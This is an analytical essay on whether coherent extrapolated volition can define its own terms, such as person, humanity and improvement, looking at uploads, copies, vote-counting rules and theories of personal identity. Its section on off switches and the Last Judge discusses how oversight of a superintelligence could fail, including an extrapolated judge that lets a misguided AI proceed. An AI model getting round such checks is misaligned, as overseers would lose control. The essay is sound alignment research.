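# Whether coherent extrapolated volition can define its own terms: persons, humanity, knowing more, thinking faster, growing up together

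## What coherent extrapolated volition is and which concepts it relies on

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what goal to give a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. Its programmers would have it work out what humanity would agree in wanting if people were better informed, thought better and had matured together, and then act on the answer. They would not give it a list of values. Yudkowsky (2004) set out the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, written for the Singularity Institute, the research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to a note in the finished version, the essay stayed current for only two days, but Yudkowsky's later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps most of the core definition.

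Coherent extrapolated volition is meant to spare programmers from settling moral questions for everyone. But its definition relies on words like "person", "humanity" and "together", which suit a world where each mind stays in one head from birth to death. It is an open question what the definition would mean if that stopped being true.

### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. He describes this sense in several ways: Fred would be disappointed by box A, he would look back and wish he had chosen otherwise, he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and he would have picked box B if he had known where the diamond was. These descriptions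 agree in Fred's case but might not for harder wishes.

The harder wish in the essay concerns AI. Someone wants to know what Fred, a hunter-gatherer, thinks the code of a superintelligence should look like. He would need years of education to answer, and he would have to face moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. The essay adds that different "Everett branches" of Fred would probably write different AIs. The term comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of an event happens, each in its own branch of reality. Today's Fred might not even recognise those educated Freds. Yet some of the wishes he already has are relevant. For example, he has never heard of paperclips or solar systems, but he would not want anyone to fill a solar system with paperclips.

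Extrapolation means going from the Fred of today to what he would want. The AI takes a readout of his brain, or an approximate model of his mind, adds what it knows about the world, does "something complicated", and arrives at an account of his volition. The programmers have to write the first version of that complicated step, and Yudkowsky calls this version the initial dynamic.

### The clauses of the definition

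The definition applies this to everybody at once, and it comes as a string of short phrases that the essay itself describes as poetic.

- "Knew more" corrects mistakes of fact, as with the diamond.
- "Thought faster" corrects poor thinking. A person who has rigged up an elaborate system of ropes and sticks to reach a banana might, after another week's thought, see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky stretches the phrase to cover thinking smarter as well, up to giving a mind more neurons.
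- "Were more the people we wished we were" discounts impulses that a person disowns. Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but a look inside his mind shows that he simply hates Steve. Fred also hopes to outgrow hatred. A Fred with less of it would be horrified by the plan, so the plan is no part of his volition.
- "Had grown up farther together" has the AI model people in one another's company, arguing and influencing each other, and not as each would turn out alone in a padded cell.
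- "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" tells the AI to leave options open where the future hangs on decisions that humanity has not yet made.
- "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" has it act on agreement.
- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" lets people keep out of the calculation those desires that they would not want it to include.
- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows renormalization, Yudkowsky's word for the procedure rewriting or replacing itself according to what the extrapolated people want.

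Arbital's summary of the improvements lists more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better knowledge and control of oneself. It does not include growing up together.

Three quantities measure how trustworthy an extrapolation is. Spread is unpredictability, as when the AI can only assign a 30 per cent chance to Fred wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would turn down a banana if given one and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person whose wishes were extrapolated. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the result seemed obvious to him. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

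Coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference in 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a mild, muddled one in 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted objections to carry more weight than instructions. If our remote future selves probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody now can follow, that is a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake but a decent reason to stop anyone destroying the supply. Where spread and muddle are too high, the AI should stop or call a programmer rather than guess. He accepts that "humanity wants nothing in particular" is a possible result.

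Later in the same essay he takes some of this back, deciding that rules requiring broad agreement might make it too hard for people to escape the programmers' first attempt. He therefore moves those rules from the core of the initial dynamic to optional extras. The exact rules for combining volitions were never a settled part of CEV, but the plan to consult people as they would be is settled, and it requires people to consult.

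### Why a procedure and not a list

The obvious alternative is to write down what is good and have the AI pursue it, but the list may be wrong. In an example on Arbital, ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence would have asked for glorious deaths in battle, and a modern list might look no better to later generations. Lists also leave things out. Yudkowsky pictures human motivation as a sum of hundreds of components, U1 through U245. Programmers who copied only the first ten would get an AI indifferent to the other 235, which might, for example, keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. Clever Greeks would have noticed that people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and would have looked for a way to let the AI take account of that.

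A list can also fail because a word on it may turn out to refer to nothing. An ontology is the set of kinds of things that a picture of the world contains, such as persons, atoms, gods or quantum states. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics. Atoms are not fundamental in the new picture, which may not include them at all, so the goal no longer refers to anything definite. This mismatch between an agent's values and its new picture of the world is an ontological crisis. De Blanc proposes a method for translating the old goal into the new picture.

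People go through this too. An everyday example from LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of CEV has taken place, is a believer who loses faith in God. Suppose she had organised her life around doing what God wants. Once she concludes that there is no God, her main aim no longer refers to anything, and she has to rebuild her preferences from what remains. Some of them, such as kindness to her neighbours, may survive more or less intact, but others may not. A superintelligence that followed a list of preferences she wrote while she still believed would try to please a God it could not find.

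Here CEV looks like an improvement. The AI consults the woman, or a model that can simulate how she would lose her faith and what she would then conclude. In a small example from the 2004 essay, Fred expresses his hope of outgrowing hatred as a hope to become a "celestial being of pure energy". Yudkowsky supposes that Fred's wish to be free of hatred grows stronger over the years, even after he learns that celestial beings are a myth. The AI can still find this wish because it looks for it in Fred rather than in the words he used.

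That only works as long as there is a Fred to look in. "Person" is an entry in an ontology, just as "God" and "atom" are. A procedure that takes its values from persons no longer depends on the object-level words that name what is good or right, but it depends entirely on the words that define the procedure, including "person".

### The concepts inside the procedure

Arbital acknowledges that even terms such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem "complicated and value-laden". Each term depends on facts so ordinary that people don't usually state them.

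- A *person* is whatever has a volition to extrapolate. The AI has to know where one stops and the next begins, and that the Fred who comes out of the extrapolation is still Fred. In ordinary life one body goes with one mind and one train of memories, so nobody has to decide which of these makes him Fred.
- *Humanity* supplies the extrapolation base, the set of beings whose volitions the AI extrapolates and combines. It helps a good deal that everyone now alive has human parents and that no living species shades gradually into ours.
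- *Existing* puts a date on the base. Yudkowsky grounds it in "humanity's billions as they exist today", which works if everybody is either alive or dead on a given day and the dead stay dead. Arbital already has to rule on people frozen in the hope of revival. It lets them in, provided someone could in fact revive them.
- *Knowing more* requires that a new fact can enter a mind and leave the wish standing. Fred wanted the diamond before he learned where it was, and he wants it afterwards.
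- *Thinking faster* requires that extra time or extra neurons bring the same mind to its own conclusions sooner, and do not produce a different mind with different ones.
- *Growing up together* requires a cast of separate people who affect one another by talk and example, and who are still separate people at the end of it.

Nearly all of these rely on the fact that nobody can copy, divide or merge a mind. This is why we can apply "one person, one vote" by counting living bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* discusses what makes eight billion the right number of people on Earth, if that is right, and notes that even the answer "the number of human organisms" has opponents. Some philosophers hold that cutting the main connections between the two halves of a brain leaves two people in one body. Others say something similar about multiple personality or conjoined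 twins. Such cases are rare enough for a census to ignore.

Uploads would be harder to ignore. An upload is a mind run on a computer from a detailed copy of a particular brain, and whoever can run one can presumably run a thousand. Sotala and Valpola (2012), who study the merging of minds, observe that earlier work on uploading mostly allowed for copies but assumed that each would remain separate. If minds can also merge, their number can fall as well as rise without anyone dying, at least in the usual sense.

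All of this appears in some form in the 2004 essay. Yudkowsky refers to several Everett branches of Fred while asking about the volition of a single Fred, and he mentions uploads in passing. He also considers whether an AI might have to simulate people in such detail that the simulations would themselves be people, so that running the procedure would add to the population it is about. He hopes that less detailed predictions would be enough, since the wishes of a whole planet may be easier to predict than those of one person. But he recognizes that banning sentient simulations might bias the result, particularly on the question of what makes a simulation sentient, and he asks the reader to come back to him in a year.

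### Accounts of personal identity

Philosophers have several theories of what makes a later being the same person as an earlier one, and these theories conflict in exactly the cases that cause problems for CEV. "Same" here means being one individual, whether or not that individual's character has changed.

On the biological account, a person is a human organism and lasts as long as the organism does. If surgeons moved Fred's brain into Steve's head, Steve would have a new brain and Fred would be left without one. Defenders generally admit that this is hard to believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they reply that whenever we take someone to have survived or died in real life, an organism has survived or died. On this account, an upload of Fred would not be Fred, however closely it resembled him.

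Most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century have held some version of the psychological account, on which Fred continues as whoever inherits his beliefs, memories and preferences through the right chain of causes. The account's supporters disagree about whether copying the contents of one brain into another is the right sort of chain, and whether an upload would be the same person as the original presumably depends on the same dispute. Fission is a worse difficulty. If each half of Fred's brain were put into a different empty head, both of the people who woke up would have inherited his mind. Fred cannot be both, because they are two people and he is one. David Lewis answered that two people had shared Fred's body all along, until the operation. The more common answer is to add a condition that Fred survives only if exactly one person inherits his mind.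 On that rule, if brain copying counts as inheritance, a machine that copied Fred's mind into a second brain would end his existence even if it left his body and brain unchanged.

On a further-fact account, identity does not reduce to facts about brains, bodies and mental events. In the older form of the account, the extra fact is about a soul. A survey also called *Personal Identity* reports that nearly all theorists today reject souls and other separately existing entities, but that one can reject them and still believe that identity involves something more than brains, bodies and mental events. Anticriterialists, such as Trenton Merricks, hold the related view that continuity of mind or body is evidence that someone has survived, but that no list of such continuities guarantees it. On either view, an AI might measure everything measurable about two copies of Fred and still not know which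 of them was Fred.

Derek Parfit drew a different lesson from fission. If Fred is offered a transplant of one half of his brain, he has no evident reason to want the other half destroyed, even though destroying it would keep him in existence under the one-heir rule. Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters, and that Fred has reason to want someone to exist later whose mind continues his, whether or not that person is Fred. This would make part of CEV's task easier, since the AI would only have to establish that a wiser Fred stands in the right relation to the present one, not that the two are strictly identical. It helps much less with counting people. A procedure that gives each person a share in the outcome requires a count of how many people there are at one moment, which is a separate question from who survives into the next.

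### Three faults a concept can have

"Person is a contested concept" can mean several things, and they are not equally bad for CEV.

A concept can be vague at the edges, with many clear cases and some unclear ones that no hidden fact settles. For example, no one can name the day on which a developing human being becomes a person. Programmers can draw the line somewhere sensible. If the unclear cases are few compared with the eight billion clear ones, and have no unusual influence, where the line falls probably makes little difference to what the AI finds.

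It may also be impossible to apply the concept without first making a moral judgement. Yudkowsky gives the example of a six-month-old. If the AI extrapolates only from what is in the baby's mind, it may arrive at some kind of super-infant, because the idea that babies are to become adults comes from their genes and their parents and is not part of the baby's psychology. The infant's volition could be what its present mind would grow into if left to itself, or what the adult it would normally become would want. Yudkowsky calls the choice between these a fundamental moral question whose answer is not obvious. Programmers who make that choice take a side on how to treat children, which is the sort of decision they were supposed to leave to humanity.

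The remaining fault is that a concept may have no clear meaning once the facts change. In the *Blue Book* (available online from the Wittgenstein Project), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a man who on even days remembers only the even days of his life, and on odd days only the odd ones. His appearance and character may also differ between the two. We could know everything about this man and still not know whether to count him as one person or two. Wittgenstein says we might be inclined to adopt any of many related uses of the word "personality". The ordinary use developed where memory, body and character go together, so it doesn't settle how to apply the word when they separate.

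This differs from vagueness because it can affect even the clearest cases. Fred today is clearly one person, but once two copies of him are running, it may no longer be settled how many people there are. Sider (2001), in *Criteria of Personal Identity and the Limits of Conceptual Analysis*, discusses words for which several candidate meanings fit our usage equally well, and says that the resulting indeterminacy is "not exactly vagueness or ambiguity". Drawing a line doesn't resolve it, because the old concept has no boundary to sharpen, so somebody has to choose a successor to that concept.

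Philosophers can disagree about which fault a given case shows. One might say that two running copies are obviously two people, so there is no fault. Another might say that the word "person" no longer settles the case. A third might say that choosing between "one" and "two" is a moral choice, because it decides how much say Fred gets in the future of the world. If that is right, a concept that loses its meaning when the facts change also depends on a moral judgement, and a moral question has to be answered before CEV can be used to work out what people would want.

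The programmers also can't refer the matter to the extrapolated people, at least not at the first step, because the AI needs some notion of a person to find the people whose opinion it is to extrapolate. Yudkowsky writes that "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", and that the initial dynamic has to be well defined in an engineering sense before it can improve on itself. He makes fun of anyone who would ask what definition of the nonsense word "flongy" they would choose if they were flongier. The question for CEV is whether "person", "humanity" and its other terms are clear enough to start the procedure without the programmers first deciding matters as contested as the ones they built it to postpone.

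## The case that a rough definition will correct itself

Yudkowsky argues that the opening definitions don't have to be very good. Programmers should do their best to get the initial dynamic right, he writes, "but they do not need to be perfect". The first version only has to be satisfactory, meaning precise enough to run and good enough to answer very complicated questions about what people would want. Those questions can include what should replace it.

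He gives three versions of that question, each broader than the last. The AI could ask which procedure for extrapolating volitions people would want, or what the code of a safe AI should look like. Or it could look for any code that humanity wants to run, which might not extrapolate anybody's volition.

A new country is in a similar position. The electoral roll for its first election will contain mistakes, but the parliament it elects can pass a better electoral law. Suppose the programmers' definition of a person wrongly leaves out ten million of the world's eight billion people, or one in 800. The remaining 7.99 billion can decide to let them in, and the missing votes would matter only if everyone else were split almost exactly in half. So a definition can be wrong about many people and still give the right answer about who else should have a say.

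Yudkowsky compares the initial dynamic to an AI that improves its own code. Nobody has to write a superintelligence by hand if they can write a program smart enough to make itself smarter. Similarly, programmers could tinker with the initial dynamic for years, and it could make obvious improvements to itself before it rewrote itself entirely. Arbital suggests that the AI might first learn to do what its programmers know they mean, and take its understanding of phrases like "extrapolate a human" from the programmers. This would only have to last until the AI first rewrote itself.

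### Improving a definition in rounds

This looks circular, and Yudkowsky addresses the problem in a reply to Samantha Atkins, who had asked whether a few unusually wise people might have better goals than everybody put together. He says the AI can learn what wisdom is only from people's judgements of it, so it can't start by consulting the wise, because it can't yet identify them.

That is the point of his joke about "flongy". You can ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, but not what definition you would choose if you were wiser, because that question already contains the word you are trying to define. Yudkowsky then imagines asking the person who is wiser by that definition for a second one, and so on, while the AI tracks the growing distance from the original person. In his words, the order of evaluation "cannot be recursive", but it can "iterate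 into a steady state".

The same method would work for "person". The AI can put the question of what the word should mean to the billions of people it already knows about, and then to anyone they say it should have asked. It can't start by asking all persons, correctly defined, because it doesn't have the correct definition yet.

The idea can be written in symbols, though the 2004 essay doesn't do so. Let D₀ be the initial dynamic, and let F(D) be the procedure that the AI, using D, concludes people would want it to use next. The AI computes D₁ = F(D₀), then D₂ = F(D₁), and so on until it reaches some D* for which F(D*) = D*. The changes stop there because D* is self-endorsing: people consulted under it would choose to keep it. D₀ can be wrong as long as this process leads from it to a good D*.

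A rough definition might not correct itself. *Mahatma Armstrong CEVed to death*, a post on LessWrong, describes a man who wants to be more altruistic. He extends his concern to all sentient creatures, then to all living things, and eventually to objects as well. Each version of him wants to make the next change. The last version, Armstrong 7, hates the destruction of anything and would end life because living things destroy so much. The original man would be appalled, and the post does not treat Armstrong 7's values as any better for having developed from the original man's.

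One commenter considers letting the first man block any change if he would object to where it eventually leads, but points out that a committed racist could then never lose his racism. As a compromise, the commenter suggests allowing only two or three steps between a person and his extrapolated self. A limit of this kind might well contain the problem, and Yudkowsky's measure of distance is partly meant to provide one. But the example shows that approval at every step is weak evidence that the last step is good.

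### Who counts as an individual

Yudkowsky asks "How would you define what constitutes an 'individual'?" while explaining why the AI shouldn't simply grant each person their own wish. He answers that programmers should start with the people alive today and combine their volitions into a single decision, which can then settle whether anyone else joins. Chimpanzees, for example, might get citizenship at the next renormalization. According to Arbital, living people can also include other mammals and the dead if they would want to after extrapolation. Presumably uploads and copies could join in the same way.

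Yudkowsky wants a collective decision first because people could move from it to an individualist system, but not back. Suppose the programmers began by giving every individual a separate domain, in which only that individual's extrapolated volition counted. They would have to define what an individual is, and what happens when one individual affects another. If they made a mistake, nobody could fix it, because no individual's volition could change the rules that divide individuals from one another. If the programmers began with a collective decision instead, that decision could still create separate domains if people would want them. Yudkowsky calls this a "one-way hatch", and says he would favour an individualist start if people could move only from an individualist system to a collective one.

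Another questioner, Christian Rovner, objected on libertarian grounds to the coercion this allows. Yudkowsky conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design an initial dynamic that permits coercion, even taking the hatch into account. He defended this choice by saying that he isn't sure libertarianism is correct and would rather not decide for everyone.

The collective start also allows changes that can't be reversed, because people who can vote to enlarge the extrapolation base can also vote to shrink it. Yudkowsky calls it "a real possibility" that 80 per cent of humanity would turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation, and would vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. The AI would then stop consulting the people who lost the vote, so nobody in the next round would object. He refuses to rule this out in advance because he thinks programmers who adjust CEV until it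 gives the answer they like might as well abandon it. He guesses that people would give the successor system a permanent bill of rights, but he won't write it for them because, he says, he would get at least three rights out of ten wrong.

### Off switches

All of this assumes that someone would notice if the first version were badly wrong. The simplest safeguard is the rule that the AI stops rather than guesses, which is meant to make a failure visible and harmless. According to Arbital, if the AI finds no coherent sense in which people want to avoid being eaten by a paperclip-making machine, the programmers have most likely "picked a silly way to construe somebody's volition" and should rethink the definition.

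The programmers can't keep revising the definition indefinitely. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts, which he puts at 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-two logarithm of three), and he thinks a team that needs more is incompetent. Arbital adds that if the programmers went through a dozen definitions, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose flaws were all hidden, not the first without flaws.

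Yudkowsky's other safeguard is the Last Judge, a person the programmers choose for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge looks at the predicted outcome before the AI acts on it and answers either 1, to go ahead, or 0, to stop. Yudkowsky doesn't allow the judge to send back corrections, because a judge who could do that would be choosing the future for everybody. Arbital considers putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn only that the judge refused.

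A Last Judge would have a hard job. Yudkowsky asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000, and expects that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He thinks that something about any good future is bound to horrify us. A Last Judge would therefore have to work out whether an outcome is horrifying because it is a real mistake or only because the judge's conscience is outdated, and would have only that conscience to judge by. In 2004 he wasn't certain that the plan would need a Last Judge, and he described setting one up safely as "nontrivial".

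These safeguards would catch some bad definitions of "person". If the AI extrapolated a potted plant in Fred's place, somebody would probably notice. The safeguards would help less against a wrong definition that still produces a clear, orderly answer. The AI would have no reason to stop, and the Last Judge could spot the mistake only by already having a view about what a person is.

*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes how an extrapolated judge could fail, even though it might be wiser. In its example, programmers try to extrapolate a particular man and give the result an off switch. Because they misunderstand what kind of thing a human mind is, they extrapolate something that has the details of the man's neurons but isn't him. The resulting mind is clever enough to work this out. Since it did not begin as a human being, it feels deeply uncomfortable about vetoing a project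 that humans started, so it lets the AI run even though it sees that the goal is bad. The real man doesn't object either, because he never understood the problem.

This story applies to a more elaborate plan on Arbital, but not to the Last Judge of the 2004 essay, who is an ordinary living person. In the Arbital plan, the AI extrapolates the people who contributed to the project and gives them a yes-or-no vote on the outcome for everyone. If they vote no, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everybody else's welfare if they had the power to. If the contributors reject that result too, the AI shuts down. The vote and the outcome both depend on knowing how to extrapolate a person, so if the programmers have misunderstood how to do that, the same mistake will probably affect both.

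The same critique includes an objection to the idea that a procedure is sound if the minds it produces approve of it. Suppose a mind called Dave approves of an extrapolation only if the outcome is Dave. Requiring approval favours minds like his. It also excludes anyone who understands what is wrong with the procedure, since that person would not approve. This affects the argument about rounds of improvement, because the rounds stop once a procedure produces minds that approve of it.

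### One person with two hundred copies

Suppose a world has 100 people. One of them, Fred, has had himself uploaded and now has 200 running copies, so there are 300 minds. To combine their volitions, the AI needs a counting rule for how much weight each mind gets. It might give one vote to every running mind, or it might give one vote to each of the 100 original people and have Fred share his with his copies.

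Now the AI tries to work out which counting rule people would want. Suppose that after learning more and thinking it over, Fred and his copies would still favour counting every running mind, and the other 99 people would still favour counting original people. This needn't be selfishness, since a thoughtful person could hold either position.

If the AI starts by counting running minds, the rule for running minds wins by 201 votes to 99. If it starts by counting original people, the rule for original people wins by 99 to 1. Each rule is self-endorsing (F(D) = D in the notation above), so the AI keeps whichever one the programmers happened to give it.

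Economists call this property self-stability. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) treats a constitution as a voting rule for ordinary business together with a rule, possibly a different one, for changing the constitution. A constitution is self-stable if a society following it would not vote to change it. The paper studies which constitutions can survive, but a constitution can survive without being right. It also finds that in some situations no voting rule is self-stable, so repeated revision might never settle. Fred's world instead has two stable rules and no neutral way to choose between them.

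Not every dispute about copies ends like this. It depends on how many there are.

| Fred's copies | Votes for counting every mind, if every mind votes | Votes against | What happens to that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51 | 99 | People replace it |
| 98 | 99 | 99 | Tie |
| 200 | 201 | 99 | People keep it |
| 890 | 891 | 99 | People keep it, with 90 per cent in favour |

With 50 copies of Fred, self-correction works as Yudkowsky hopes. If programmers start by counting running minds, people will replace that rule with the other one, so both starting rules lead to the same result. The results differ only when Fred has more than 98 copies.

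Extrapolation might also change people's minds. With 200 copies, only 52 of the 201 Freds would have to switch sides for the mind-counting rule to lose, by 151 to 149. Since they began as the same man and would hear the same arguments, probably either all of them would switch or none would. If there is an argument about copies that every well-informed person would accept, the AI should find it from either starting point. Yudkowsky similarly promises that if some chain of moral logic is so evident that anyone with an open mind must follow it, the initial dynamic will arrive at it in the next round, though he doesn't expect that such a chain exists.

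### Fixing the date and asking for coherence

A defender of CEV can reply that the example starts too late. Yudkowsky bases the initial dynamic on the people who exist today, and nobody has copies today. If the programmers define the base as the people alive on a date before Fred is uploaded, there are 100 votes and no dispute about how to count them. Those 100 people then decide how to treat copies, and Fred gains no vote by copying himself later.

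This answers the example for a world with no copies in it yet. It also works if the hundred are feeling generous and would like every running mind to vote from now on. Once Fred had made 200 copies, the other 99 would regret that rule and be unable to undo it. But Yudkowsky wants the AI to look ahead for regrets like this, and to change the rules now if people would predictably scream later. The AI can therefore reject the generous rule on the hundred's behalf while they are still the only voters.

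The snapshot doesn't help if the copies are already running when the programmers switch the AI on. The programmers could choose an earlier date, but their choice would then decide the outcome. A date before the copying gives the future to the 99, and a date after it, with every mind voting, gives it to Fred. Either choice might be reasonable, but the programmers would be making it themselves, so the correction would come from outside the procedure.

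The other reply is that CEV requires coherence, which is more than a bare majority. A rule backed by 201 votes out of 300 has only 67 per cent support, and the rest strongly oppose it. The rule of counting original people has 99 per cent support among the voters it counts. If a rule needed, say, 90 per cent support to be acceptable, only the second would pass. So requiring coherence can sometimes settle the choice between self-endorsing rules when majority voting can't.

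How much it achieves depends on what happens to a rule that falls short. If 90 per cent must agree before the AI may *change* a rule, the mind-counting rule survives easily, because only a third of the 300 minds want to drop it. Yudkowsky made the coherence rules optional because, he writes, compromise is almost impossible to get rid of "if you have to compromise on how to get rid of it". If instead a rule needs 90 per cent agreement to *stay*, the AI gets no answer in Fred's world and stops. That is safe, but it returns the question of copies to the programmers.

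Enough copies would also defeat the threshold, since 890 of them give Fred's side exactly 90 per cent of the minds. Measuring coherence can't settle whether these are 891 separate people agreeing. Coherence, by Yudkowsky's definition, rises "as more humans actively agree", so the AI must already know how many humans there are before it can measure it. Considering strength of feeling doesn't solve this, since each copy may feel as strongly as Fred does. If a rule needs 90 per cent to stay, the demand for coherence makes a difference when Fred has between 99 and 889 copies. With fewer than 98, a simple majority would have replaced the mind-counting rule anyway, and with 890 or more the rule passes both tests.

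### More than one end point

Yudkowsky writes that different satisfactory starting definitions "may fall into different self-consistent attractors", meaning end points that many starting points lead to, though they may also all converge on much the same place. He suggests that the AI could survey the possible starting procedures and their end points to see whether one obviously stands out, perhaps by extrapolating what humane philosophers would think of them. If several end points are each the best by their own standard, he responds "okay. Whatever", provided that we end up in what he calls a Nice Place to Live.

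That attitude is sensible if the end points are all pleasant and nobody much minds the differences between them. Programmers affect the future through accidents anyway, and he gives the example of a bird chirping outside their window. A difference in who has control is harder to dismiss. In Fred's world, one end point gives him and his copies two-thirds of the votes, and the other gives them one vote in a hundred. The survey wouldn't necessarily settle it either, because if Fred is a humane philosopher, the AI first has to determine whether to count his opinion once or 201 times.

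A commenter on *Mahatma Armstrong CEVed to death* imagines ten trillion moral starting points leading to only a thousand end points, and concludes that the process must be flawed because the outcome would depend more on the process than on the values people began with. Another commenter replies that most searches for a good solution have far fewer acceptable results than starting points. That seems right, so the number of end points can't tell us whether CEV works. That depends on whether the factors that determine which end point is reached are the ones that should.

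In a later comment, Yudkowsky proposes a more cautious policy, under which an AI facing several attractors should keep satisfactory avenues open and "not try to decide itself". In Fred's world, this would mean acting only on what people want under both counting rules. That could cover a good deal. Nobody wants to be turned into paperclips, so the vote against it would be 300 to 0 under one rule and 100 to 0 under the other. According to Arbital, CEV should in any case prevent disasters of that sort and leave people to choose their own pizza toppings.

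The policy gives no guidance on decisions that the AI can't leave open. If the copies need computing power to keep running and the 99 want it for something else, doing nothing is also a decision, and it favours whichever side controls the computers when the AI is switched on.

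## The case that the definitions already settle moral questions

Fred's 200 copies are one case of a wider objection to CEV. On this objection, programmers can't postpone the moral questions, because they answer some of them when they define the terms of the procedure. The argument has four steps:

1. What the AI ends up doing depends on how the programmers define a person, the group whose wishes it combines, and an improvement to somebody's mind.
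2. Each of these has several reasonable definitions, and they can lead the AI to do different things.
3. Programmers who pick one definition over another either make a moral judgement or pick arbitrarily.
4. They can't leave the choice to the extrapolated people, because the AI needs definitions of the same terms before it can extrapolate anyone.

The fourth step leads to a regress. The programmers could ask a second group of people to define the terms for finding and extrapolating the first, but they would need definitions to find the second group too. Either this goes on forever and the AI never starts, or the programmers eventually supply a definition themselves. Yudkowsky accepts this, so the disagreement is mostly about how much depends on that first definition and what kind of choice it is.

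The third step may overlook that programmers could choose a definition because people would find it easy to agree on, whether or not it is morally best. Arbital defends consulting everyone now alive largely on this ground, describing the living as a Schelling point, an option people settle on because each expects the others to do the same. A commenter on the same page doubts this, since a rich person might propose weighting people by their current influence, a traditionalist might include everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might want future generations to count. The commenter adds that if the aim is to avoid conflict, the natural rule would give each person enough influence to have no reason to fight. Equal weights would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator. They may well be fairer, but fairness is a moral reason for choosing them.

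### Improving one mind

CEV's defenders already concede part of the second step. Arbital lists the fact that CEV's own terms seem "complicated and value-laden" among the reasons CEV is too hard for a project's first AI. It suggests teaching the AI what its programmers mean by the terms. That could deal with the complexity, but it helps less with the terms being value-laden, because an AI that learns exactly what its programmers mean by an improvement also learns any moral views that meaning contains.

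CEV gives the extrapolated person more self-control, for example, but Arbital notes that this raises questions about "which parts of the self normatively get to control which other parts". Suppose Fred sometimes wants to devote his life to his work and sometimes to his children. A Fred with more self-control would presumably stick to one, but adding self-control doesn't determine which one.

Arbital also discusses someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, and offers several sensible ways for an AI to help. The AI could find out what this person would pick from all three at once, or measure which pizza would make them happiest. It could let them choose and only check for poison. Or it could ask what they would want after learning that their preferences are circular, although the answer might depend on how someone explained this to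 them. Some other methods are plainly wrong, such as giving pepperoni to a vegetarian who would enjoy the taste, but the sensible ones could still produce different pizzas. The choice of method hardly matters for pizza, but it would matter if someone had circular preferences about how to treat animals.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, asks how anyone could choose among such methods. He examines the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealised version of you would value. This view relies on the same kind of improved person as CEV, though it isn't specifically about AI. A machine with "maximise paperclips" written in a known place in its code would be fairly simple to improve, because its designers could give it more knowledge and check that the goal stayed the same. But people's values are mixed up with their beliefs and habits, so nobody can hold the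 values fixed and improve the rest.

In one of Carlsmith's examples, a novel with no false statements or logical errors turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She would call this brainwashing before reading the book, but afterwards she would say it had opened her eyes. If her extrapolated self has to know everything, it presumably has to know what is in the novel. The phrase "knew more" doesn't determine whether the resulting egoist is a wiser version of her or a damaged one.

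Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing an idealisation procedure, and finds problems with each.

- The procedure could simply give the person full information. But facts alone may not settle conflicts between things she values, and the result may depend on the order in which she learns them. A being with full information would also be very unlike her. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and can't explain why. The ordinary Joe Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies.
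- The procedure could follow the person's present views about how to improve herself. But these may conflict with one another, and nothing could then correct them if they were mistaken.
- The procedure could be the one her idealised self would endorse. But that is circular, and too many procedures would pass. Someone who brainwashed her into loving paperclips could also make her grateful for it.

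The regress also arises for a single person. Suppose the right answer is whatever ten copies of her would conclude after a thousand years of thought. She might ask why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years, or why nobody checks the copies' work. Wherever the process stops, its conclusion could contain a mistake that a longer process would have found.

Despite these problems, Carlsmith still sees a use for idealised selves. He allows that different procedures might largely agree, and that some vagueness is harmless, since there are bald people even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes. Few of his possible selves would want to fill the universe with helium, and he can reasonably pay attention to what most of them share. But in his view they have only as much authority as he chooses to give them. That is workable for an individual, but the programmers of CEV would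 have to decide how much authority eight billion people's hypothetical selves should have over the actual people.

### From one mind to a group

Even if the AI could extrapolate each person perfectly, it would still have to combine the results. Thomas Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, argues that this is a different kind of task. One man, whom he calls Gregg, already wants things and could object to the result of extrapolating him. Humanity is billions of people who disagree, including about how to resolve disagreements, and they don't form another being with its own wishes who could object. The programmers create something like that being when they choose a rule for combining people's wishes.

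If the AI makes no improvements at all, Gregg stays as he is today, but there is no single "humanity" to leave unchanged until someone chooses a combining rule. "What humanity wants" can therefore refer to many possible mappings from billions of people to a single set of wishes. Cederborg also warns against assuming that a group's wishes will be good for its members. Gregg might want to become an upload and let all his biological cells die. Their death wouldn't show that anyone had misunderstood him. Similarly, an AI might correctly follow a group's wishes and harm its members.

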